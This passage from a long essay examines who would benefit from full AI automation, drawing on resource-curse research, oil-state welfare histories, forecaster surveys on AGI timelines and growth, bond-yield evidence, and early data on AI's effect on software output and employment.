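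Drago and Laine expect AI's curse to be stronger than oil's because oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, and people still have to pump and guard it. They answer the common objection that owners will always need customers by arguing that owners need them only to get the things they want. An owner who wants a palace or a colony on Mars can have machines build it without selling anything to the public.

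### What money can't yet buy

Drago and Laine expect money to matter more than ever after artificial general intelligence (AGI), though others expect it to stop mattering. Rich people now struggle to turn money into results because they need talented people, who are rare, hard to recognise and often care more about their work than their pay. With AGI, anyone with enough computers could run copies of the best AI researcher, and an investment fund could start hundreds of AI-run companies without finding human founders.

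Talented outsiders would then lose their usual way of overtaking people with more money. In the best case, Drago and Laine imagine a richer and more unequal Norway, where everyone lives well but nobody moves up. In a worse case, the owners at the time of automation become a permanent aristocracy. Voters might prevent this, but Drago and Laine cite *The Great Leveler*, a history of inequality, which found that large reductions in inequality have come from total war, revolution, state collapse and plague, and hardly ever from deliberate policy.

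This argument is stronger about power than about comfort. In a very rich world, someone who owned half a planet would live about as well as someone who owned a whole one, so the gap between them would matter mainly for influence and positional goods. New technology brought down many past aristocracies that thought they were permanent, largely by making other people useful as workers, merchants or soldiers, whereas full automation would make people less useful in those roles.

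### Taxes don't depend on goodwill

One reader of *The benevolence of the butcher* replied that states collect taxes by threatening force, not by relying on companies to be kind. If most income goes to capital, a state can tax capital or own some of it, and in a democracy the voters control the state. The reader added that capitalists rely on benevolence too, since a factory owner has a title deed and expects the police to enforce it. If power always followed usefulness, many people who live on inherited shares would have lost it long ago. AI might strengthen elected governments, because machines could carry out the law without officials bending it.

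The essay answered that such arrangements last because each side still needs the other. Without that need, institutions might survive for a while out of habit, but owners could wear them down by lobbying. An owner who lobbies for lower taxes risks almost nothing, unlike a revolutionary, who risks death. A government whose army ran on one company's robots would also listen to that company before listening to people it didn't need.

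Pensioners are a good test of the two views. They do little paid work and can't strike, yet in most rich democracies they receive more public money than any other group, partly because they vote. So people can keep a large claim on output when nobody needs their labour. But workers support pensions because they have parents and expect to grow old themselves, and governments still need those workers. Pensions show that votes can protect people's incomes while elections count, but they are weaker evidence that elections would still count if nobody needed the voters' labour.

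In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) are much more optimistic. They expect wages to collapse, possibly below what a person needs to survive, while most people become vastly better off. They run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work as soon as possible, so they have a commercial interest in this conclusion. But they are right that people live on investments, rents and government payments as well as wages.

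Children used to work on farms and in factories. As machines made families richer, parents stopped sending their children to work, and the children's lives improved even though they no longer earned money. This shows that people can live well without being useful to employers, but those children had parents who shared their income.

Their other comparison is Qatar, where migrants make up about 94% of the workforce, while citizens receive minimum pensions of over $5,700 a month and can retire at 50. Barnett and his co-authors think machines could do the work that migrants do there, and all of humanity could live as the citizens do. That works only for people whose country owns machines or can tax them. As Growiec and colleagues note, it makes no difference to a country's inequality whether the profits from automation go to foreigners or to AI systems that nobody controls. A poor country whose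 workers lost their jobs to foreign-owned robots would have little to redistribute.

The historical trend gives better support. Over the last century, social spending in developed countries has risen from single-digit percentages of GDP to between 15% and 35%. Barnett and colleagues take this as evidence that the rich have limited political power, because they would already have blocked redistribution if they could. That is a fair point about today's democracies, but the trend comes from a century in which workers were needed, so it can't show whether redistribution would continue if they weren't.

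They also calculate that if American GDP and tax revenue rose tenfold, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year. Ten times today's federal revenue is over $50 trillion, which would cover the payments' cost of about $40 trillion a year. But more than four fifths of today's revenue comes from personal income and payroll taxes, which fall mostly on wages. If wages collapsed, Congress would have to replace most of the tax system with taxes on capital for revenue to rise tenfold.

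### Would a few shares be enough?

Many families also own a house or a pension fund, and Barnett and colleagues think even small holdings could pay for a comfortable retirement. But ownership is very unequal. Growiec and colleagues cite estimates of the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. The estimates for the United States are 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for shares in listed companies.

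Even so, a small share of a much larger economy could be worth a lot. The poorest half of the world's people own about 2% of its wealth and receive about 8% of its income. Suppose output rises 20 times, all of it goes to owners of capital, and everyone's share of capital stays the same. The poorest half would then receive 40% of today's world income, about five times what they get now. If output rose only 1.5 times, they would receive 3% of today's world income, well under half of what they get now.

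This example is optimistic about the poor, because they mostly own land, houses and livestock, which might not gain value as fast as chips and robots. Many people own nothing. Growiec and co-authors therefore favour giving everyone a stake in the machines, or a basic income that rises with capital income.

Shares are worth something only while someone enforces their owners' rights. Kulveit (2026), in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, complains that economists writing about this future change a few numbers in their models but assume that society keeps its basic structure. Property law is the obvious example. The 2023 essay calls shares pieces of paper and suggests giving people part of the control over the machines instead. Each citizen would hold a fragment of a cryptographic key, and the AI would accept an order only if enough citizens contributed their fragments. One person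 withholding a fragment could not paralyse the country, but millions doing so could stop a dictator. But whoever builds the machines could install software that ignores the key.

### What oil states do with their money

Oil has already made some governments nearly independent of their people's work, with very different results. Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Between 1995 and 2014, each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's small circle kept the money, they fell only from 263 to 109.

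Oman's government wasn't always generous. In 1968, after the discovery of oil, Sultan Said spent 75% of the budget on defence, 1.3% on health and 0.8% on education. He thought schools bred rebels, and told British diplomats that Britain had lost India because it educated the people. But a rebellion had broken out in the south in 1965, and the rebels' main grievance was poverty amid oil wealth. By 1970 a second group was attacking towns in the rest of the country. The sultan's son Qaboos overthrew him with British support and more than doubled public spending within a year. The number of schools rose from 3 in 1970 to 68 in 1973.

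Eibl and Hertog found the same pattern worldwide. In oil states where a mass movement threatened to take over the central government, secondary school enrolment 15 years later was about 15 percentage points higher than in those without such a threat. Access to health care also became more equal. Separatist movements had no such effect, probably because better public services don't satisfy people who want their own country.

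This weakens the hope that dictators with robots will be generous. Qaboos shared the oil money largely because he might otherwise have lost his throne, and a robot army would have made losing it much less likely. Drago and Laine add that a ruler who shares out of fear can stop once the danger has passed. Eibl and Hertog expect welfare programmes to outlast the danger, because cutting them gives opponents a cause to rally around. But a ruler who could easily crush those opponents wouldn't need to worry about that.

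Small payments might be the worst choice for a ruler who can still be overthrown. *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence* (Cordella and Onder, 2020) finds that giving away a large share of oil wealth can prevent conflict, but a small share can trigger it. In their analysis, direct payments to people prevent conflict best.

Democracies have done better, at least when democracy came before the oil. Norway had been a stable democracy for decades before it found oil, and its oil fund now holds over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 for each citizen. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly strong democracies did not. Alaska has paid every resident a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. Politicians can still cut the payment, as the governor did by about half in 2016.

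The resource curse may be weaker than Drago and Laine suggest. Many studies that find oil bad for health and schooling compare oil states with equally rich countries that have no oil. Since oil is what made those states rich, it would be fairer to compare them with what they would have been like without it. Eibl and Hertog mention a few studies that attempt this and find that resources helped. Drago and Laine's example of the Democratic Republic of Congo is also poor evidence. About three quarters of the country's people live in extreme poverty despite its $24 trillion of minerals, but those minerals are still in the ground, and the country has been through terrible wars.

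### The price of generosity

Generosity could be much cheaper in a robot economy than in any oil state. The table shows what it would cost to give everyone today's average income.

| Output compared with today | Share of output needed | Left over, in multiples of today's output |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 67% | 0.5 |
| 5 times | 20% | 4 |
| 20 times | 5% | 19 |
| 100 times | 1% | 99 |

If output rose to only 1.5 times today's level, paying everyone today's average income would use up most of it, and the machines' owners would have strong reasons to refuse. If output rose to 20 times today's level, they could make the same payments and still have 19 times today's world output for themselves.

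Foreign aid gives some idea of how much people share with strangers who have no power over them. Rich countries' governments give roughly 0.3% of national income, and some of that serves their own interests. If those who control the machines gave at that rate, output would have to reach more than 300 times today's level before their gifts could provide everyone with today's average income. That would take about 22 years at 30% annual growth and about 61 years at 10%. Providing a quarter of that income, enough for a modest life, would still require output to rise more than 80-fold.

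Competition between states could deter them from sharing even 5% of output. Drago and Laine warn that a state that pays a basic income may fall behind one that doesn't. In the simple growth model used earlier, with cheap machines (A = 1), a state that diverted 5% of output from investment to a basic income every year would grow by 25% a year instead of 30%. After ten years, its economy would be about a third smaller than it would otherwise have been.

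A fixed sum would cost much less. If the state waited until output was 20 times today's and then paid out an amount equal to today's income each year, its economy would never be more than about a sixth smaller than it would otherwise have been, because the payment would soon be a tiny share of output. The state could avoid even that loss by taking the money from what owners spend on themselves. But people on a fixed income would gradually be outbid for land and other positional goods.

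In *Four Futures* (2016), the sociologist Peter Frase assumes that machines will do most of the work. He asks whether there will be enough for everyone and whether a ruling class will survive.

| | Equality | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| Abundance | Communism: people have what they want and work only if they like | Rentism: owners charge everyone else for using machines and designs |
| Scarcity | Socialism: people share limited resources fairly | Exterminism: the rich protect themselves and abandon or kill the rest |

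The oligarchy in *A Medium Scenario* is closest to rentism. Frase saw that under this system, people without jobs can't pay the owners' fees. He expected some to find work as designers, lawyers and guards, but machines could do those jobs too. Owners would then have to give people the money to pay the fees, as the oligarchs of 2035 in effect do with the basic income.

If output rises only 1.5 times and a few people control it, the danger is exterminism. To those few, everyone else would be a large expense and a possible threat. They could let people die without planning a massacre, by moving behind walls, no longer paying for hospitals and food, and using their robots only when hungry people tried to get in.

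### Would rulers pay for science?

Frase's grid leaves out medicine, which costs far less than feeding everyone. Running ten times as many human trials as today would cost about $1.4 trillion a year at today's prices. That would be 0.8% of world output if output grew to 1.5 times today's level, and 0.06% if it grew to 20 times. Even a ruling group that refused to share could therefore easily afford medical research, especially if machines did most of the work.

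Those who control the machines might block research for political reasons. *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2002) argues that rulers often obstruct technology that would make them richer because it can also enrich rival groups or cause unrest, and a ruler who loses power can't tax the extra wealth. The paper finds that rulers block change mainly when they are fairly secure but still afraid of losing power.

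A made-up example shows why. Suppose a new technology raises the income of a ruler who stays in power from 1 to 1.5.

| Ruler's position | Chance of keeping power without the technology | Chance of keeping power with it | Expected income without it | Expected income with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very secure | 99% | 98% | 0.99 | 1.47 |
| Fairly secure but afraid | 90% | 50% | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Strongly challenged | 30% | 35% | 0.30 | 0.53 |

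The very secure ruler can take the small extra risk of allowing the technology, and the strongly challenged ruler will probably fall without some success to show the public. Only the ruler in the middle row does better by blocking it.

Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why some countries industrialized late. The Russian tsars at first opposed even railways, and Austria-Hungary's rulers feared that trains would spread revolution. Between 1860 and 1913, industrial output per person rose more than fivefold in Germany, whose landed elite felt secure, but only 2.5-fold in Russia. The tsars changed their minds after losing the Crimean War, when staying backward had become more dangerous to them than industrializing. Their original fears proved correct, since the new industrial cities helped produce the revolution of 1905.

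Rulers protected by a robot army would be in the top row, so this theory predicts that they would allow research. Rulers are more likely to block it earlier, when they have replaced only some of their soldiers. Automated science also threatens rulers less than nineteenth-century industry did. Factories created rich businessmen and filled cities with workers, and both groups demanded power. A laboratory run by robots creates neither group and doesn't require the educated public that Sultan Said feared.

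Members of an oligarchy would still have reason to fear one another, and they might agree to freeze AI research so that nobody could overtake the rest. If medicine depended on better AI, the freeze would also slow work on treatments that threatened none of them, such as a drug for Alzheimer's disease. Rivalry between countries would instead speed up research, though it would push that research towards weapons first.

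A secure ruler can also damage science out of conviction. Stalin was about as secure as any modern dictator, yet he backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, whose followers got genetics banned in the Soviet Union in 1948. Even excellent research by machines could have no effect if the ruler refused to believe the results.

The best reason to expect rulers to fund medicine is that they fall ill and grow old. In September 2025 a live microphone caught Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping, both 72, talking about organ transplants and living to 150. Altman has invested $180 million in Retro Biosciences, a company that works on ageing, and investors started another, Altos Labs, with $3 billion. Such people would probably fund research on cancer, dementia and heart disease, which kill ordinary people too, but they would have less personal interest in malaria.

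They would also need other people to test the treatments, since only large trials reveal rare side effects and sensible rulers wouldn't want to be the first to try them. This would give ordinary people a little value that machines can't replace, at least until simulated patients become reliable. They still wouldn't have much bargaining power, because most trials would easily find volunteers, and many people would take part just for the free treatment.

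### Would the treatments reach everyone?

Treatments for HIV show that a medicine can be cheap to make and still take years to reach the poor. Doctors in rich countries began using effective drug combinations in 1996, at more than $10,000 per patient each year. In 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered a version for $350. Large treatment programmes in Africa did not begin until a few years later, and millions of people died in the meantime. The treatments spread only after campaigners, rival manufacturers and foreign governments intervened. Under a united oligarchy, there might be no rival manufacturer to undercut the price.

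Some treatments would reach everyone more easily than others. Even a selfish ruler benefits from vaccinating the whole population, because infections spread from the poor to the rich. A pill is much easier to copy than a treatment made in a laboratory from each patient's own cells. The first CRISPR medicine, which is made that way, costs $2.2 million per patient in the United States, although robots could make it far cheaper.

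Rulers might withhold a treatment for ageing even if it cost almost nothing. They could reserve it for people who stayed loyal, since few punishments would frighten someone more than losing fifty extra years of life. They might also fear that longer lives would make land scarcer.

A treatment that stopped aging could do political harm even if everyone received it. Dictatorships sometimes end because the dictator dies, as in Spain, which held free elections less than two years after Francisco Franco's death in 1975. A ruler who had a robot army and did not age would be much harder to outlast.

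## What do forecasters expect, and what do the data show?

Governments and researchers already measure much of what would distinguish rapid post-scarcity from bounded progress. The table compares what those measurements might look like in each case 10 or 15 years after machines take over most work.

| Indicator | Rapid post-scarcity | Bounded progress | Does it tell them apart? |
|---|---|---|---|
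| Growth of world output | 30% a year or more | Moderate to very fast | Only partly |
| Labour share | Falls towards zero | Falls towards zero | No |
| Robots | Far more of them, far cheaper | Far more of them, far cheaper | No |
| Prices of manufactured goods | Fall close to zero | Fall a lot | Only partly |
| New drugs approved each year | About ten times as many as now | Up to three times as many | Yes, but late |
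| Life expectancy | Rises by decades | Rises a little faster than now | Yes, but later still |
| Income of a typical household | Rises with output | Falls far behind output | Yes |
| Long-term real interest rates | Rise sharply | Rise or fall | Disputed |

A collapse in the labour share or a billion cheap robots would show only that machines were replacing workers, which happens in both trajectories. Growth is a weak test too, because factories that build factories could raise output sharply without much new science. Growth figures also might not reflect a medical revolution. Jones's essay, as Conversable Economist notes, raises the possibility that better health will matter more to people than any extra growth.

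New medicines and longer lives would be the clearest signs of rapid scientific progress. But if trials and review still take about eight years, a drug that AI designs in 2030 won't reach patients until about 2038. Shorter trials or a higher success rate in Phase 2 would show up years earlier. Household income can be used to test the political claims in each scenario, since it shows how much of the extra output reaches people who own little.

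### When might machines match people?

Forecasts of when AI will match people depend heavily on who answers and what exactly the question is.

| Who | When | What they forecast | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | Published 2018 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2061 |
| Computer scientists | 2023 | Machines outperform people at all cognitive and physical tasks | 2047 |
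| Users of Metaculus, a forecasting website | April 2026 | The first "general AI system" | 2032 |
| Expert panel of the Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | AI beats a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |

The institute published its dates in June 2026, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Its panel gave an 80% chance of reaching this point before 2100, so the median would be later than 2050 if it included the possibility that AI doesn't get there this century. The definition is demanding, because a single occupation that is hard to automate would delay the date. But definitions don't explain all of the disagreement, since the computer scientists of 2023 gave an earlier date for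 machines that could also do all physical work, which sounds harder.

The Metaculus forecast has changed the most. O'Neill and colleagues note that its median was 2062 in 2020, so the predicted date moved 30 years earlier in about six years. Good forecasters should expect to revise their dates in both directions, so a shift this large in one direction suggests that the early forecasts underestimated AI progress.

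Forecasts with the shortest timelines usually rely on METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete. O'Neill and colleagues use a doubling time of seven months, or a little over threefold growth each year. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimate 4 to 4.5 months, or six- to eightfold growth each year, in their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* for the AI Futures Project. Neither figure is enough to forecast a date, because nobody knows how long a task AI would have to complete before it could run a hospital ward.

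### What would follow in the economy?

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked separately how fast AI will advance and what will happen to the American economy if it does. They surveyed 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the paper.

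Respondents estimated the chances of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI researchers compress years of work into months or days, AI outperforms every freelance software engineer, and robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if AI can do the task as cheaply and reliably as people do today. This scenario comes close to full automation, at least in what machines can do. On average, the economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance, compared with 47% for moderate progress and 39% for slow.

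The table shows the median forecasts for 2050.

| United States | Recent figure | Economists, overall | Economists, if progress is rapid | AI experts, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55% | 54% |
| Labour share | 55.5% | 50% | 45% | 40% |
| Wealth of the richest tenth | 71% | 75% | 80% | 80% |
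| Median household income, after inflation | $80,610 | $93,175 | $100,000 | $95,000 |

Even the AI experts' median forecast is far below explosive growth. In their written answers, the economists most often argued that new technology spreads slowly, noting that electricity and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. Their typical 80% range for growth in the rapid scenario was wide, from 1% to 7%.

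These forecasts are weak evidence about life after full automation, because the forecasters don't expect full automation by 2050. Even if AI progress is rapid, the economists expect more than half of adults to be in the labour force and only 6% unemployment. They predict that firms will have machines able to do most jobs but will still employ people in those jobs 20 years later. That would require unusually persistent obstacles. Factories had to be rearranged before electric motors brought much benefit, whereas a general-purpose robot could work in a building designed for people. But someone would still have to build hundreds of millions of robots, and governments might protect jobs.

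The income forecasts fall short of plenty for all. On the economists' rapid path, the economy would be about 2.3 times as large in 2050 as in 2025, but the median household's income would be only 24% above its 2023 level. The AI experts predict faster growth but a lower median income than the economists do. Part of the gap between output and income comes from population growth, and respondents answered the questions about output and income separately. Still, both groups seem to expect most of the gains to go to people who are already well off.

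O'Neill and colleagues trace most disagreement about growth to whether forecasters expect AGI. Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion when they divided the variation in economists' growth forecasts for 2030 into its sources. Disagreement about growth at a given level of AI progress accounted for 16% of the variation, and disagreement about AI progress itself accounted for only 0.3%. Nearly all the rest came from each economist's own uncertainty.

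The second figure is so small because these economists don't expect even very capable AI to change growth much, so disagreeing about its likelihood barely changes their forecasts. An economist at the 25th percentile gives rapid progress a 7% chance, and one at the 75th gives it 20%. If rapid progress adds one percentage point to growth, that difference changes the overall forecast by 0.13 points. If rapid progress brought growth of 30%, the same difference would change the forecast by more than 3.5 points.

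The method also understates disagreement about AI. Karger and colleagues merge the slow and moderate scenarios, so disagreement about which of the two is more likely counts as disagreement about economics. The scenarios also stop at 2030, so in the 2050 forecasts, differing views about the next 20 years of AI progress count as disagreement about economics too. O'Neill and colleagues compared published studies, and the more pessimistic ones considered only models like GPT-4. Both explanations can therefore be partly right, but economists might not become much more optimistic about growth if they learned that AGI was close.

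### Do interest rates predict a boom?

Investors have money at stake on these questions. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that investors' beliefs should show up in long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. People who expect to be much richer in 20 years have little reason to save now and good reason to borrow, and people who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save. Either belief should raise interest rates, because there would be fewer savers relative to borrowers. Share prices are harder to interpret, because extinction would make shares worthless while fast growth might make them more valuable.

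In the simplest version of the theory,

real interest rate = impatience + γ × growth in consumption

Impatience is the extra return people demand just for waiting, and γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. With impatience of 1%, γ equal to 1 and growth of 2%, the real interest rate is 3%. If everyone were sure of 30% growth, the rate would be 31%.

Chow and colleagues tested the link between real interest rates and growth using inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Higher real rates tended to come before faster growth over the following 10 to 20 years. They found a similar link in 89 countries with professional inflation forecasts. The bond evidence covers only two or three decades of overlapping periods, and none of the four countries has ever grown at close to 30% a year, so it can't show how rates would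 behave before explosive growth.

In August 2026 the US Treasury sold 30-year inflation-linked bonds at a real yield of 2.973%, the highest in nearly 25 years, according to Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026). Multpl's *30 Year Real Interest Rate* (2026) shows a 30-year real rate as low as −0.44% in November 2021. Rates have risen a lot since then, but their current level would not be strange in an ordinary economy.

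In an earlier forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded from low long-term interest rates that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or markets were badly wrong. Halperin was more careful in a March 2026 interview, when the 30-year rate was 2.75%. He said markets weren't confidently predicting 30% growth, but that it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether they expected 5% growth (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026).

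His caution should probably go further. Suppose investors think that growth will either stay at 2% for 30 years or jump to 30% after the first 20. With the same impatience and γ as before, the 30-year real rate depends on the chance they give the boom:

| Chance of a boom | 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 25% | 3.8% |
| 50% | 5.0% |
| 100% | 11% |

The interest rate rises slowly at first as a boom becomes more likely, because a boom would make people about 11 times richer than they would be without one. People that rich would hardly notice the money from a bond, so investors value the bond almost entirely for what it would pay if no boom came. A one-in-four chance of a boom would therefore add less than a percentage point to the rate. Current rates are good evidence that investors aren't sure of a boom, but they don't show that investors have dismissed it.

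It is also hard to tell how much of a one-point rise is due to AI. Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* (2026) shows that real yields jumped after President Trump's "Liberation Day" tariffs and again when the war between the United States and Iran began. Haver Analytics attributes most of the rise in underlying rates across countries to growing government debt. AI companies are also borrowing heavily to build data centres, and Halperin thinks this is probably pushing rates up already. The borrowing would have this effect even if the data centres never made anyone richer.

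The theory also assumes that the people who buy bonds will share in the boom. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a new paper by the economist Caleb Maresca in which they may not. In his model, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. The rate falls because AI moves wealth towards owners of risky assets such as shares, and everyone else, expecting to be poorer, wants safe savings. Low rates are therefore compatible with a boom that enriches only a few people, the outcome that pessimists about power fear. Maresca's earlier *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) found, by contrast, that rates should rise before AI arrives if each household's share of the AI workforce will depend on its wealth when AI arrives.

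Bond yields seem to fall in response to major AI releases, which is the reaction that is hardest to explain with Chow and colleagues' theory. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) looked at American bond yields around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls occurred mostly around releases after which Metaculus users expected AGI sooner.

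The standard theory implies that the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by about 0.05 points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or post-scarcity, by about 0.1 points. Either would be an odd response to faster AI progress. Maresca's explanation fits better. It also fits a related finding, mentioned by Andrews and Farboodi, that yields fall around the release of closed models but rise around the release of open ones, which anyone can download and run. Perhaps investors expect open models to spread the gains more widely, but the data aren't enough to tell.

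The prospect of longer lives also complicates the test. If the fear of extinction makes people save less, the hope of living to 150 should make them save more, to pay for the extra decades. Someone who believed everything in the rapid story would have reasons to save more and reasons to save less.

### More code, but not many more products

Programmers have adopted AI faster than most workers, but much of the gain on individual tasks can fail to reach the finished product. A July 2026 study by He and colleagues covered 802 developers whose pull requests, the batches of code they submit for review, had roughly doubled. In September, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. In McKinsey's August report, 37% of surveyed firms reported some effect on profit from AI, the same share as a year before.

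Amdahl's law, used earlier for slow experiments, gives a rough estimate of how far the work other than coding limits releases. If programmers code 2.8 times as fast but release only 1.3 times as much, coding must be about 36% of the work of a release. The rest includes deciding what to build, reviewing the code and testing it. The true share could differ, because 2.8 is the top of a range and some of the extra code may be worthless. At a 36% share, making coding instant would raise releases by only 56%. If coding stayed 2.8 times as fast and AI sped up half of the remaining work by the same factor, releases would rise by 78%. If AI sped up all of the remaining work that much, releases would rise by 180%.

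The national figures show even less. In the baseline that Karger and colleagues use for 2025, American output per hour was growing by about 1.9% a year, close to its usual pace. They cite an estimate that people used generative AI in only 3.35% of working hours in 2024, so one would expect little change. Even if AI had doubled what people produced in those hours, total output would have had a one-time increase of only about 3%.

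AI may already be reducing employment among young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in 2025 that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13%, relative to other workers, in the jobs most exposed to AI. In their August 2026 update, employment of these young workers was 19% below that of their peers. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark, but it was no steeper at firms that had adopted AI, so something else may be causing it. Wages in the most exposed American industries haven't fallen. Labour force participation was 62% in February 2026, about what would be expected with an ageing population.

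Robots have had even less time to affect the figures. The best humanoids cost about $100,000 each, more than most workers earn in a year, and companies still have to find work that these robots can do reliably.

All these data come from an economy in which people still do most of the essential tasks. In the earlier example with 100 equally important tasks, machines do a thousand times as much as people. If each remaining task keeps its one original worker, output only doubles by the time machines have taken over 50 tasks, then reaches ten times its original level at 90 and a thousand times at 100. An economist measuring output at the halfway point couldn't tell whether the other 50 tasks would take five years or a century. Similarly, in Jones and Tonetti's simulations, futures with completely different endings look alike for 75 years.

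So the modest gains of 2026 are consistent both with weak links that last and with weak links that AI is about to remove. The gap between code and releases could later help show which is right. If AI keeps improving for ten years and releases still lag far behind, that will be good evidence that people are hard to replace in the rest of the work. If releases catch up within two or three years, the forecasts of 3.5% growth will look much too low, at least for industries that don't need robots.
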